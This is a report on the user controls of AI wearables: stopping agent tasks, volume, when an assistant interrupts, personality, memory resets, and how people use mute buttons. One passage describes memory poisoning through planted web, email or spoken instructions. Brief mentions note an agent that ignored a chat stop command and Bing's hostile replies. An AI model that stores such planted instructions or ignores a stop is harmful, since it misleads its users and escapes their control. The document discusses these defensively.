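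Engineers usually wire an emergency-stop button so that a broken wire stops the machine. A wearable could work the same way, with each task continuing only while the device stays connected and keeps renewing the task's permission. But then losing the connection in a train tunnel would end every task, and the wearer couldn't switch off the device and leave a task running. This precaution probably makes sense only for tasks that could send messages or spend money without asking.

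### Muse Charm and Bee

The agent in Meta's Muse Charm runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud. According to *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent keeps working on longer tasks after people close the app. Switching off the Charm probably doesn't stop it either. These tasks can have real consequences. In one of Meta's examples, the Charm offers to book a cheaper flight to Rome.

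Meta's Muse asks the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) confirms that purchases on the Charm need approval. A wearer who refuses stops at least that action. Users can also see everything Muse has done and plans to do, choose whether it can send email or only read it, and disconnect a service at any time. They can watch the browser Muse uses, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so they might notice a task going wrong before it finishes.

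Meta's announcement doesn't describe a command for cancelling a task in progress, though it may not list every command. A wearer could tell Muse to stop in the chat, but that kind of control failed for Yue. Disconnecting the affected service is probably more reliable, because it removes the agent's access instead of relying on it to follow an instruction.

Muse also has a separate agent, Sentinel, that could support a stronger stop. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without its approval. If users could tell Sentinel to refuse everything, Muse might keep computing but couldn't send or buy anything. Meta presents Sentinel as an automatic check that asks the user for permission when needed, not as a switch for the user.

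Any stop control for Muse should also work without the Charm. The device is small enough to misplace, as TechSpot points out, and losing it wouldn't end tasks already under way. The Muse app is the obvious place for a second control.

Bee's tasks appear more modest. Amazon describes "suggested actions" based on conversations and emails. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* reported plans to connect Bee to Gmail and calendars so it could draft emails and create meeting invites. Cancelling a draft is less urgent because it does no harm until someone sends it. A meeting invite is riskier because a calendar may notify the guests as soon as Bee creates it.

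Bee's button is unlikely to help, because it mainly controls recording. Bee's help pages explain how to reset or disconnect the device, but disconnecting the wristband from a phone wouldn't necessarily break a link between Bee's servers and Gmail. A wearer who wants to be sure can remove Bee's access in their Google account settings, which should work even if Bee's app has frozen.

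## Adjusting volume, interruptions and personality

A stop command stops one remark or one task. If a pendant makes the same kind of remark six times a day, the wearer needs a way to prevent it. The wearer could adjust the assistant's volume, how often it speaks unprompted, when and where it stays quiet, which people and topics it ignores, or its tone.

### Volume and the hearing-aid rules

US law already regulates volume on one kind of ear-worn device, the hearing aids that adults with mild to moderate hearing loss can buy without a prescription. *Over-the-counter hearing aid controls*, from the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), limits their output to 111 decibels of sound pressure at any frequency. The limit rises to 117 decibels, twice the sound pressure, when the aid has input-controlled compression switched on, which amplifies loud sounds less than quiet ones. Testers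 measure the output at full volume with a 90-decibel input tone. Every aid must also have a volume control that the user can adjust.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened both requirements before finishing the rule in 2022. Its proposal allowed 115 decibels, or 120 for an aid with both compression and a volume control, according to ASHA's *otc proposed regs and consensus comparison chart*. Hearing-care associations wanted a limit of 110. AudiologyOnline reports that after more than 1,000 public comments, the FDA lowered the maximum output and required a volume control on every aid.

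These rules don't cover an AI assistant unless its maker sells it as a hearing aid, and the decibel limits wouldn't suit a pendant, whose speaker is on the chest rather than in the ear. But the same division of control would work well for assistants. The regulator sets a maximum volume to protect hearing, and the wearer chooses any level below it.

A pendant with a speaker needs a text-only setting as well as a volume control, because lowering the volume alone can't make it discreet. In open air, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the pendant hangs 25 centimetres from the wearer's ear and a colleague sits a metre away, the colleague hears it only about 12 decibels more quietly than the wearer does. In a quiet office, that is often loud enough to follow.

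### How an assistant decides to interrupt

A proactive assistant offers help that nobody has asked for, so it needs a rule for when to speak. Ideally, it would weigh the likely value of a remark against its likely cost. Let *p* be the probability that the wearer wants the remark, *B* the benefit of a wanted remark and *C* the cost of an unwanted one. Speaking is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

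*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If an unwanted remark does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the assistant should speak when *p* is above 0.5. In a meeting, an unwanted remark might do four times as much harm. The threshold would then be 0.8, so a fixed threshold can't suit both situations.

Working systems use rougher scores. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for wearables such as smart glasses and earphones. A language model reads a description of what the wearer sees and hears, along with phone notifications and personal preferences, and rates the need for help from 1 to 5. The assistant acts only if the score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 3.

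Suppose a pendant scores 60 moments in a day this way, and the wearer would welcome help at 10 of them. The numbers below are invented. The last three columns show what happens if the pendant speaks at each row's score and above.

| Score | Moments when help is welcome | Moments when it isn't | Helpful remarks | Missed help | Unwanted remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
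| 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 adds three helpful remarks and three unwanted ones. Lowering it again to 3 adds two helpful remarks and six unwanted ones. For a wearer who feels that one helpful remark makes up for two unwanted ones, the best threshold is 4. If the same wearer spends the day in meetings and needs two helpful remarks to make up for each unwanted one, the best threshold is 5.

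With a threshold of 3, the pendant stays silent at 40 of the 50 moments when help is unwelcome, but more than half of its remarks are still unwanted. Help is unwelcome for most of the day, so even a fairly low error rate produces many interruptions.

The trade-off also appears in tests by Yang and colleagues, who tried several methods with the same small Llama model. A method adapted from an earlier desktop assistant offered unneeded help in 30.6% of cases and missed needed help in 1.7%. When the researchers showed the model worked examples with reasoning and user preferences, it offered unneeded help in only 1.2% of cases but missed needed help in 22.9%. Their own trained version offered unneeded help in 9.5% of cases and missed needed help in 3.0%. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better training can reduce the total.

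These rates don't predict what would happen on a real day, because the cases were mostly written descriptions that language models generated from 200 human examples, and the researchers chose the mix of cases that did and didn't call for help.

A maker could let wearers adjust the threshold with a slider from "quiet" to "chatty". But a language model produces the score, and an update could change how readily the model gives a 4. The same slider position might then produce twice as many interruptions. A limit such as "no more than three unprompted remarks an hour" would mean the same thing after an update, and ordinary software could enforce it.

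### What studies of proactive wearables found

*Mirai* (Fang, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2025), an early example of a proactive talking wearable, combines a camera, Bluetooth headphones and a clone of the wearer's own voice to encourage good habits. When the wearer reaches for a soda, the cloned voice says, "My body deserves better than this."

Mirai limits interruptions in two ways. Its model is instructed to wait until the wearer has been silent for a while and nobody else is talking. A separate rule lets a new observation prompt the assistant only when the situation becomes relevant to the wearer's goal, or at every third time step while it stays relevant. This reduces repetition, but someone working beside a bowl of crisps could still get reminders all afternoon.

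Fang and colleagues demonstrated Mirai in three scenarios but did not run a user study, so they did not measure how often it interrupts at a bad time. They also do not describe a setting that lets the wearer make it speak less.

*LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) measured interruptions. Its assistant whispers one to three words through a headset during a conversation, for example to remind the wearer of a name. A small language model listens continuously and decides when help is needed. A larger one then writes the words, or produces none if it determines that help isn't needed.

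When the small model spoke in synthetic test conversations, it did so at exactly the right turn about three-quarters of the time. It also spoke at about three-quarters of the turns that called for help. Both figures rose to about 90% when the researchers also counted the turn before or after as correct. A whisper that arrives one turn late may still be useful, though a late reminder of someone's name can be embarrassing.

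The assistant also needed a record of its own remarks. On recordings of 100 mock job interviews, the small model triggered 530 attempts to speak without that record and 222 with it. The wearer would have heard about 100 remarks in either case, because the larger model filtered out the rest. Training the larger model on more examples of staying silent cut the remarks to 28, but their average usefulness rating from another language model fell from 3.68 to 3.43 out of 5.

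Fifteen people then used the system in live conversations. They spent a few minutes memorising a short text, then answered questions about it, getting 37% right without help and 87% with the whispers. On a scale from −2 (several unnecessary remarks) to +2 (several more needed), they rated the frequency of the whispers at 0.27 on average, so they wanted slightly more help if anything. They rated the disruption at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.7 when they consulted ChatGPT themselves.

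A quiz favours this kind of assistant because a hard question is an obvious cue for help. Ordinary conversation has fewer such cues. The participants also could not adjust how often the assistant spoke.

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, for glasses with a display, that learns from complaints. The team tested it on 92 hours of recordings from 20 people, who marked when they would have wanted help. Before showing a message, the software checks whether the wearer is looking at something or just walking past it, and whether the message repeats a recent one. Without these checks, the number of messages nearly doubled while overall accuracy barely changed.

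The wearer can also object aloud. If they say they don't care about the bus timetable at a particular stop, a language model turns this into a stored preference for that place. These preferences reduced unneeded help by 5.8%. Three-quarters of participants said the system was not intrusive, and the rest were neutral. But they were judging help generated from recorded situations, which is easier to tolerate than a real interruption.

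Participants disliked generic questions about whether they needed help, and preferred facts such as a train's arrival time. By that standard, many of Friend's messages were poor reasons to interrupt. Roytburg got check-ins both when she was quiet and when her surroundings were loud ("Hey Eva, everything okay?"). A maker could remove such check-ins without losing any information the wearer needs.

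Newer research suggests that choosing when to speak is still difficult. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tests assistants on video from the wearer's viewpoint and a year of personal memories. An assistant gets credit only if it says the right thing at the right time and is silent otherwise. The best version scored 42.4%, up from a baseline below 10%. The task may be even harder for pendants that only have audio input. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) notes that most research on proactive assistants uses visual input.

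Some people prefer to choose when an assistant responds. In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) gave six people an assistant worn behind the ear that answers only when they press it. Several liked using it only at selected moments, but participants also expressed interest in more proactive help. An "only when I press" mode would suit the first preference, and wearers could switch out of it when they wanted suggestions.

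### Quiet hours, places, people and topics

Quiet hours are the most dependable of these settings because ordinary software can check the clock before a message goes out and block the message, whatever the language model's score. Quiet places work the same way but use the phone's location, which is less precise. Location data can usually show that the wearer is at the office, but not reliably whether they are at their desk or in a meeting room.

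A simple rule against interrupting any conversation would disable some products altogether. The whispering assistant is useful only during conversation. *WSCoach* (2025), a system for audio glasses, plays a sound within one or two seconds of the wearer using a word they want to avoid, and this feedback would be much less useful after the conversation.

To recognise and ignore a particular person, such as a colleague, the device would need a stored sample of their voice, which they may not have agreed to give. Responding only to the wearer's speech avoids this problem because the device needs only the wearer's sample.

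Topic filters work only if the device understands the conversation. Roytburg was wearing Friend during a phone call in which her partner broke up with her. Afterwards she found the message "The vibe feels really intense right now. You okay, Eva?" When she asked for advice, the pendant replied that it had caught only "fragments". A filter for relationship problems might have failed for the same reason. The assistant would be safer if it stayed silent whenever it had too little speech to identify the topic.

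The word "ignore" can also mislead, because a pendant that stops commenting on a person or topic may still record and store the audio. A settings menu should therefore offer "don't comment" and "don't keep" as separate options.

Preferences also change. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* suggests that a wearer might want detailed guidance while learning a task, occasional reminders later and sometimes none at all. *Pro²Assist* (2026), which tested step-by-step help on 20 people, also raises the concern that experienced users may find such help intrusive. The survey of smart glasses warns against treating each dismissal as a permanent preference. Someone who says "not now" to a medication reminder at a funeral probably still wants tomorrow's. The assistant could apply "not now" for an hour and ask before making it permanent.

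### Friend's personality

A company can easily change an assistant's tone by editing the system prompt, the written instructions given to a language model before each conversation. One edit can change the tone of every customer's device at once.

Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, modelled the pendant's personality on his own. WIRED reporters who tested it earlier in 2025 got a version that made fun of them and called their meetings boring. Schiffmann told Roytburg that he "lobotomized" it after complaints. "I realized that not everyone wants to be my friend," he said. Roytburg, who got the milder version, would have preferred the ruder one.

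The change removed an option for people who liked the original, and the milder version still interrupted Roytburg's meeting. Rudeness and frequent interruptions are separate faults that need separate settings. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that people differ in how much initiative they welcome, and that population-wide rules are not enough for long-term use.

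There is still a good case for some maker control. Many buyers never open the settings, so the default matters, and a company that learns its product is insulting distressed people should fix it for everyone. The hearing-aid rule suggests a compromise in which the maker sets limits that no wearer can exceed and offers a choice of tones within them. Telling wearers before an update changes the personality would also help, particularly on a product sold as a companion.

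A tone setting is less reliable than quiet hours because it works only if the language model follows it. A wearer who chooses "never sarcastic" may still get an occasional sarcastic reply.

### Where the settings should be

By the earlier estimate, an assistant says about 20 words while the wearer gets out a phone and finds a control. A setting two menus down takes longer to reach. Searching through an app during a conversation can also be ruder than the assistant's remark that prompted the search.

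Putting every setting on the device would be worse, because each new press pattern makes the others easier to confuse. Combining functions avoids extra patterns but removes choices. For example, someone who double-presses the Echo Frames just to stop phone notifications also loses access to Alexa.

Volume and a temporary "be quiet" command are the best candidates for controls on the device itself, because wearers need them at short notice. The quiet command could expire after an hour, so that a wearer who forgets about it doesn't miss a week of reminders. A vibration could confirm the command silently. Settings for people, topics, quiet hours and tone can stay in the app, since wearers can choose them in advance and need a screen to review them.

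The hearing-aid regulation does not require the volume control to be on the aid itself, but the outside of the package must state whether the aid needs a phone or other separate controller, what type, and how it connects (eCFR). A similar label would help people buying a pendant, who might otherwise not realize that they need their phone to turn it down. The argument for a physical volume control is stronger for a pendant than for a hearing aid, because everyone nearby can hear the pendant.

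## Resetting conversation, memory and device

Setting a pendant to speak less often doesn't correct the information it has stored. If it has the wrong name for its wearer, it will keep using that name until the wearer clears or corrects the data. "Reset" can mean anything from restarting the pendant to deleting the wearer's account.

### Five layers of stored state

The session context usually lasts the shortest time, because it starts empty with each new conversation. In a chat app, the user presses a button to start one. An always-on assistant has no such button, so its software has to use another signal, such as a long silence. The Bee Pioneer stops capturing after 15 minutes of silence by default, according to Bee's troubleshooting guide, and the wearer can extend this to 24 hours. That pause would be a natural point to clear the context too, though a long dinner without one would still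 count as a single conversation.

Long-term memory typically consists of short notes that a language model writes. Gaertner (2026) points out in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that these notes record what a system inferred someone meant more than what they said. An error in memory may therefore not be traceable to any single sentence the person said.

The device itself stores recordings it hasn't yet uploaded, its pairing with a phone, and settings such as volume. Pairing information is stored in several places. For example, owners who want to move a Limitless Pendant to Omi's app are told by Omi to reset the pendant and remove its old entry from the phone's Bluetooth list.

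The last layer is the copies on the phone or server: transcripts, summaries, backups and any audio the company keeps. The table shows what each kind of reset usually removes if the wearer's memories are tied to an online account. The table's entries are inferred from how these systems work and from makers' instructions, and individual products may differ.

| Reset | Session context | Long-term memory | Recordings on the device | Pairing and settings | Copies on the phone or server |
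|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Usually stays, because it is on a server | Stays | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| New conversation | Goes | Stays | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Memory deletion | Stays until the conversation ends | Goes | Stay | Stay | Transcripts and summaries may stay |
| Factory reset | Usually stays | Stays | Go, including any not yet uploaded | Go from the device | Stay |
| Account deletion | Goes | Goes | May stay until a factory reset | Account settings go; the device may keep its own | Should go, though backups may take longer and exported files stay |

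Factory resets on ordinary wearables follow the same pattern. Withings warns owners of its Move watches that a reset permanently deletes unsynced data but not data already in the app. Huawei recommends syncing its watches and bands before a reset for the same reason.

Some makers combine two resets in one command. Wavenote's recorder, for example, has an "Unbind and Erase" command that removes the device from the owner's account and clears its data. Owners can unbind the recorder without connecting to it, but the erasure then presumably has to wait until it next connects, so a lost recorder may still hold data.

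### One misheard word

Suppose a wearer tells a colleague over lunch on Monday, "I can't eat walnuts." The restaurant is loud, and the speech recognition drops the final "t". The transcript and the session context now read "I can eat walnuts".

A few minutes later the wearer asks for a dessert idea, and the assistant suggests walnut cake. The wearer is busy and doesn't correct it. The model now has two statements to draw on, one of them its own. That evening the server includes the walnuts in its summary of the day, and overnight the system adds "Eats walnuts" to long-term memory. If the company deletes audio after transcribing it, as Amazon says Bee does, no recording remains to show what the wearer really said.

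On Monday afternoon, the wearer could have removed the error by starting a new conversation and deleting one line of the transcript. Both steps would have been needed because the evening summary draws on the transcript. By Thursday, when the assistant drafts an order for a walnut cake, the wearer has more copies of the error to find.

| What the wearer does on Thursday | What happens to the error |
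|---|---|
| Restarts the pendant | It returns with the next question about food |
| Starts a new conversation | It returns, because the server loads "Eats walnuts" from memory |
| Deletes the memory entry | It disappears, but can return if the system rebuilds its memory from Monday's transcript or summary |
| Deletes the entry, the summary and the transcript line, but continues the same conversation | It is still in the context, and the system may store it again that night |
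| Ends the conversation, then deletes all three | It is gone from the assistant |
| Factory-resets the pendant | It returns when the wearer signs in to the same account |
| Deletes the account | It is gone from this service, along with everything else |

Correcting the assistant aloud may not work either, because "I can't eat walnuts" goes through the same speech recognition that dropped the "t" on Monday. Typing the correction in the app avoids this problem, as does saying a sentence that doesn't depend on one faint sound, such as "Walnuts make me ill." The system also has to replace the old entry, because if it keeps both, the model may use either one.

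Wearers can also carry errors from one company's assistant to another's. In March 2026 Google launched a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. In the demonstration Gaertner describes, the user pastes in a text summary of what the old assistant had stored, then adds it with one click. Someone who did this with the walnut entry and then deleted the old account would still have the error in Gemini. Omi imports transcripts from Limitless but not the audio, so a misheard word is transferred without the recording that could reveal the mistake.

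Text that someone plants on purpose can persist in the same way. A web page or email that the assistant reads might contain an instruction to remember something false. On an always-on device, the instruction could also be spoken by a bystander or a television. If the system stores it, it can influence later conversations long after the source has gone, and starting a new conversation won't remove it. Each memory should carry its date and source so that a wearer who finds a strange entry can tell where it came from.

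### Limitless, Bee and Friend

The preferred way to factory-reset a Limitless Pendant is through the phone app. Liou tells owners to open Settings, tap Pendant and select "Forget this Pendant". The light turns purple, goes out and then turns blue when the pendant is ready to pair again.

An owner who can't use the app can reset the pendant by tapping and holding its button. If the pendant shows a red light, the owner first has to clear it by holding the button for at least ten seconds.

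A factory reset deletes every recording that hasn't synced to the app. The risk is greater with the button method, because an owner whose app isn't working is also likely to have unsynced recordings on the pendant. For pairing problems, Liou suggests first closing the app and switching the phone's Bluetooth off and on, which deletes nothing.

Transcripts and other data in the account survive a reset. In *I got a new phone or logged into a new email*, Liou advises owners to sign in with the same account if they reset a pendant to pair it with a new phone, so that they keep their historical data. Each account can have only one pendant. Someone who has lost access to the old account has to send the company the serial number so that staff can unpair the pendant from their side. The company evidently keeps its own record of the pairing, so a factory reset may not be enough for someone who buys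 a pendant second-hand.

Limitless explains how to delete a recording in the *Pendant* section of its help centre and how to delete an account in another section. An owner who wants to erase a conversation before selling the pendant therefore needs to follow at least two procedures.

Bee's five-press reset is quicker. It turns the Pioneer's light blue-green and puts the device into pairing mode. Bee recommends it when the device won't pair or the owner changes phones, but doesn't present it as a way to erase conversations. Bee's transcripts and summaries are not kept only on the wristband, so owners should assume that they survive a reset. If the device no longer recognises its wearer's voice, "Retrain Voice" in the app replaces the voice profile without a reset. These instructions don't cover the newer Frontier and Eclipse.

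PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* (2026) reports that the relaunched Friend pendant forgets a conversation after roughly a month unless the wearer pays $10 a month. This would remove the walnut error, but only after about a month. If the pendant mentioned walnuts again in the third week and stored that conversation too, the month could start again. A subscriber would keep the error for longer, along with any useful memories. Forgetting a conversation may also not mean deleting it, because software can stop using a record that the company still holds.

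A reset may not help someone who dislikes their Friend pendant's personality. According to The Gadgeteer (2026), each pendant receives a random voice and personality during setup, and owners can't change either afterwards. It is unclear whether repeating setup would change them.

Schiffmann told Roytburg that wearers could destroy all their data by destroying the necklace, and a journalist's husband reportedly did this with a hammer. If that works, accidentally crushing the pendant would also erase a companion the wearer wanted to keep.

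### Whether clearing the context helps

Microsoft used context resets as an emergency measure in February 2023, after early users of its Bing chatbot published strange and hostile replies it had given, many of them in long conversations. It limited each conversation to five turns, after which the user had to start again with an empty context. Microsoft began raising the limit within days.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) later measured how much long conversations hurt language models' performance. They took 600 tasks with known good answers, such as arithmetic problems, database queries and short programs, and split each instruction into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before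 the boy is ready, then reveals the other facts one message at a time.

The researchers ran 15 models on both versions, ten times per task, for more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces. Models given all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as they did on the original instruction, so rewording wasn't the cause. Models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers.

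The drop came mostly from inconsistency. The models' scores in their best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. A fresh start therefore helps partly because it gives the model another try.

Two further tests compare repeating the facts in the same conversation with giving them in a new one. GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 when it received the pieces one by one, 76.6 when the simulated user repeated them all at the end of the same conversation, and 90.9 when it received them together in a new conversation. GPT-4o mini scored 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4 in the same conditions. Repeating the facts recovered about half of the loss, and most of the rest was recovered only in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

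Newer models still lose track. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the other three, including GPT-4o, lost between 19.3 and 22.4.

Li and colleagues then replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. Some answers probably changed by chance, since repeating an edit didn't always give the same result, so the change in the overall rate is more reliable than the two separate counts.

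The effect also depended on the task and the model. Scores rose by 22 points for writing commands for other software but fell by 13 points for programming. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on average without its earlier replies.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, gave GPT-5.2 and three open models different amounts of the history from people's real conversations with chatbots, and GPT-5 judged the replies. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse, even though 36.4% of later requests made sense on their own.

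An error can spread within a conversation. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked to switch to another. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method when its earlier reply was in the context, but wrote correct code without that reply.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the cause is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of capability in the models. If they are right, restating the request clearly may matter more than clearing the old conversation, though a wearer can do both.

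These studies support offering a "new conversation" command on a wearable, but they probably overstate how much it would fix. They all used typed or simulated messages, so the model received the user's words accurately. A pendant relies on a transcript that can contain mishearings and other people's remarks. Blanking the assistant's replies would not remove an error such as "I can eat walnuts", because it is recorded as the wearer's words, and a summary could preserve it too.

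### Automatic resets

An assistant could also clear its own context when a conversation goes wrong, which would suit a device without a screen. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, describe a system that does this by tracking the model's uncertainty. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it assigns a probability *P*(*v*) to every candidate *v*. The entropy of those probabilities is:

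*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*)

ERGO uses entropy to decide when to reset a conversation. Entropy is low when one candidate for the next token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. ERGO averages entropy over each reply. If the average rises from one reply to the next by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single request. A fresh copy of the model answers that request, and the conversation continues from there.

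On the tasks from Laban and colleagues, ERGO raised average performance by 56.6% compared with continuing the conversation without a reset. GPT-4o's score on database queries rose from 42.3 to 95.7. The timing of resets also mattered. In a test with a small Llama model on software commands, ERGO gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets after every fifth message and 4.5 for random resets.

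Khalid and colleagues tested models that are now old, and warn that a badly timed reset can lose details. The method would also miss the false statement "I can eat walnuts". The sentence is ordinary, so it is unlikely to raise the model's uncertainty, and the rewritten request would repeat it. Automatic resets may help when a conversation is muddled, but only the wearer knows that a clear statement is false.

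### What a reset costs

Each reset also removes things the wearer wanted to keep. After a factory reset, the wearer has to pair the device again and may have to restore its settings. Deleting all long-term memory to remove one wrong entry also deletes correct ones, such as the names of the wearer's children or a prescription reminder. Someone who uses a pendant because their memory is failing may not be able to supply those facts again.

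A companion's memories are much of what the customer paid for. Roytburg told Friend that her favourite colour was green, and a few days later it described her as a "bright, happy yellow" person. But when she mentioned "that Irish guy", it immediately linked this to a man who had harassed her at a bar. Clearing its memory to correct the colour would also have erased its recall of the man, one of the few things that impressed her.

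In 2024, the companion app Digi gave instructions to users whose companion was "not working out". The company acknowledged that some memories or traits can interfere with the relationship, and explained that a reset permanently removes all memories and chat history. Users could restore some memories by telling the new companion about them. The company also assured users that there was nothing wrong with resetting a Digi, which suggests that some felt guilty about it.

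People can also grieve when a company makes the change for them. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role play, and many users wrote online that they felt they had lost a partner. Those chatbots behaved differently but kept at least some of their memories, so a complete reset could be even harder on someone attached to one. Friend's 30-day limit could have a similar effect on a wearer who lets the subscription lapse, and a warning before the first memories expire would give them time to save what they want.

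Most wearers of a note-taking device won't feel anything like this. For them, a reset mainly means losing recordings or having to set the device up again. But a maker can't tell from the button press which kind of customer is resetting the device, so the app should list what it will erase before it starts.

### Selective deletion and rollback

Selective deletion removes the error and leaves the rest, but it requires a record of where each stored item came from. If the system records that "Eats walnuts" came from Monday's summary, which came from a particular line of the transcript, one command can remove all three. Without those links, the wearer has to search for each copy and may miss one.

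Software can't easily choose what to delete by itself. Li and colleagues replaced one earlier reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but on average 57.6% of replacements made no difference and 10.8% made the result worse. A reply's recency barely predicted whether replacing it would help. A wearer who wants to delete a wrong fact has an easier job, because they can search for a word such as "walnuts".

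Rollback restores the assistant's memory to an earlier state, which helps when the wearer knows roughly when the trouble began but can't find its source. Suppose the system saves a copy of its memory every night. The walnut error enters on the 3rd, and the wearer notices it on the 17th. Restoring the copy from the 2nd removes the error along with two weeks of correct memories. The system could recover most of those by reprocessing the later transcripts without the faulty line, but that takes more computing, and the language model may write slightly different notes the second time.

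A rollback can also restore something the wearer deleted, such as a conversation about their health, if last night's copy still contains it. To prevent this, the system has to apply every deletion to the saved copies too, or keep a list of deletions and repeat them after each rollback. Either way, the wearer can't undo a deletion made by mistake. A grace period of about a day before deletion becomes permanent would be a reasonable compromise for most memories, with a separate "delete now" command for anything the wearer wants gone at once.

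## How people use off and mute controls

The few studies of smart-speaker owners suggest that most rarely press the mute button. Researchers know much less about wearables, and the findings on speakers don't apply directly. A speaker should send sound to a server only after its wake word, so its owner has less reason to mute it than someone wearing an always-on pendant. The speaker's button is also further from its owner than the pendant's is from its wearer.

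### What speaker owners do

The fullest counts come from *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018). Its data are from 2017, when 17 owners of Amazon and Google speakers filled in an online diary for a week and then gave interviews at home. The recruitment notices didn't mention privacy, so owners worried about it had no special reason to sign up. The diary asked about accidental activations and about times when owners had thought of using the speaker but hadn't.

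None of the owners recorded doing anything to protect their privacy. Six reported accidental activations, which they found funny rather than worrying. The interviews then covered the controls directly.

| Among 17 speaker owners | Number |
|---|---|
| Knew about the microphone mute button | 11 |
| Knew there was a button but not how it worked | 3 |
| Did not know there was a button | 3 |
| Had used the button | 2 |
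| Would think of unplugging the speaker before muting it | 9 |
| Knew they could review their recordings | 15 |
| Had deleted any recordings | 1 |

Two owners used the mute button, and the one who used it most did so to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Both doubted that it stopped the recording. Two other owners discovered the button during the interview and assumed it would silence the speaker's voice, like the mute button on a TV remote. A few believed they could mute the microphone by telling the speaker to mute itself.

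Few smart speaker owners delete their recordings. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites 2019 research in which 26.8% of owners did not know they could delete their device's history, and 11% had deleted it.

Some people mute their speakers at particular times. In interviews for *Making Privacy Graspable* (2019), one participant said they regularly pressed the mute button before going to bed, and another mentioned using it when talking about sensitive data.

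*Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (Alorini, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes much more activity among 16 speaker owners recruited from Riyadh and Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Over a week, participants marked their speakers on a map of their home, kept a privacy diary and wrote down how they would react to invented situations, such as a speaker switching itself on during a private conversation. The researchers then interviewed them over Zoom in August and September 2024, for 35 minutes on average.

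One woman said she always muted her speaker when she didn't need it. Another participant's household turned the assistant off before private conversations, after getting recommendations that seemed to match what they had discussed. Several people unplugged their speakers, including a man who sometimes ignored the mute button. Others left the speaker on but avoided giving it sensitive information. About half the participants checked their logs or changed their settings, and the rest either didn't know how or found it frustrating.

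Alorini and colleagues don't report how many people muted, unplugged or avoided their speakers, or how often, so there are no rates to compare with the 2017 study. The contrast between the two may reflect Saudi norms about guests and family privacy, or seven more years of news about smart speakers. It may also come from the method, because the participants had spent a week thinking about privacy before their interviews. Most were men, and they gave their interviews in English rather than Arabic.

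### Why people unplug a speaker that has a mute button

Nine of the 17 owners in the 2017 study thought of the plug first. Convenience can't explain this, because pressing a button is usually easier than reaching for a plug.

Their comments suggest they trusted a mechanism they understood. One said unplugging felt safer because "I understand how electricity works", whereas the button's effect was hidden. Another pointed out that the only sign of muting was that the speaker stopped responding. A speaker that ignored commands but kept recording would look the same. Participants in the Candid Mic study also trusted a visible break in the circuit.

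*Blackout and Obfuscator* (Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues, 2018) compared a speaker's own mute button with two remote-controlled add-ons, the power cut-off and microphone jammer described earlier. The researchers visited 24 households, where 30 people aged 12 to 67 tried the three controls and then talked about them.

Every participant found the mute button the least convenient of the three controls, because they had to walk to the speaker to press it. Participants also trusted the add-ons more, partly because the speaker's manufacturer hadn't made them. But the slow restart after a power cut annoyed people, and they worried about losing another remote.

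With any off control, participants would also have to remember to check whether the speaker was off, and turn it back on, before making a request. Several felt this defeated the purpose of a hands-free device. One participant noted that a speaker without power seems no different from one that has missed its wake word. The remote-controlled plug had a red light to show that the speaker was on, but people thought red meant a fault.

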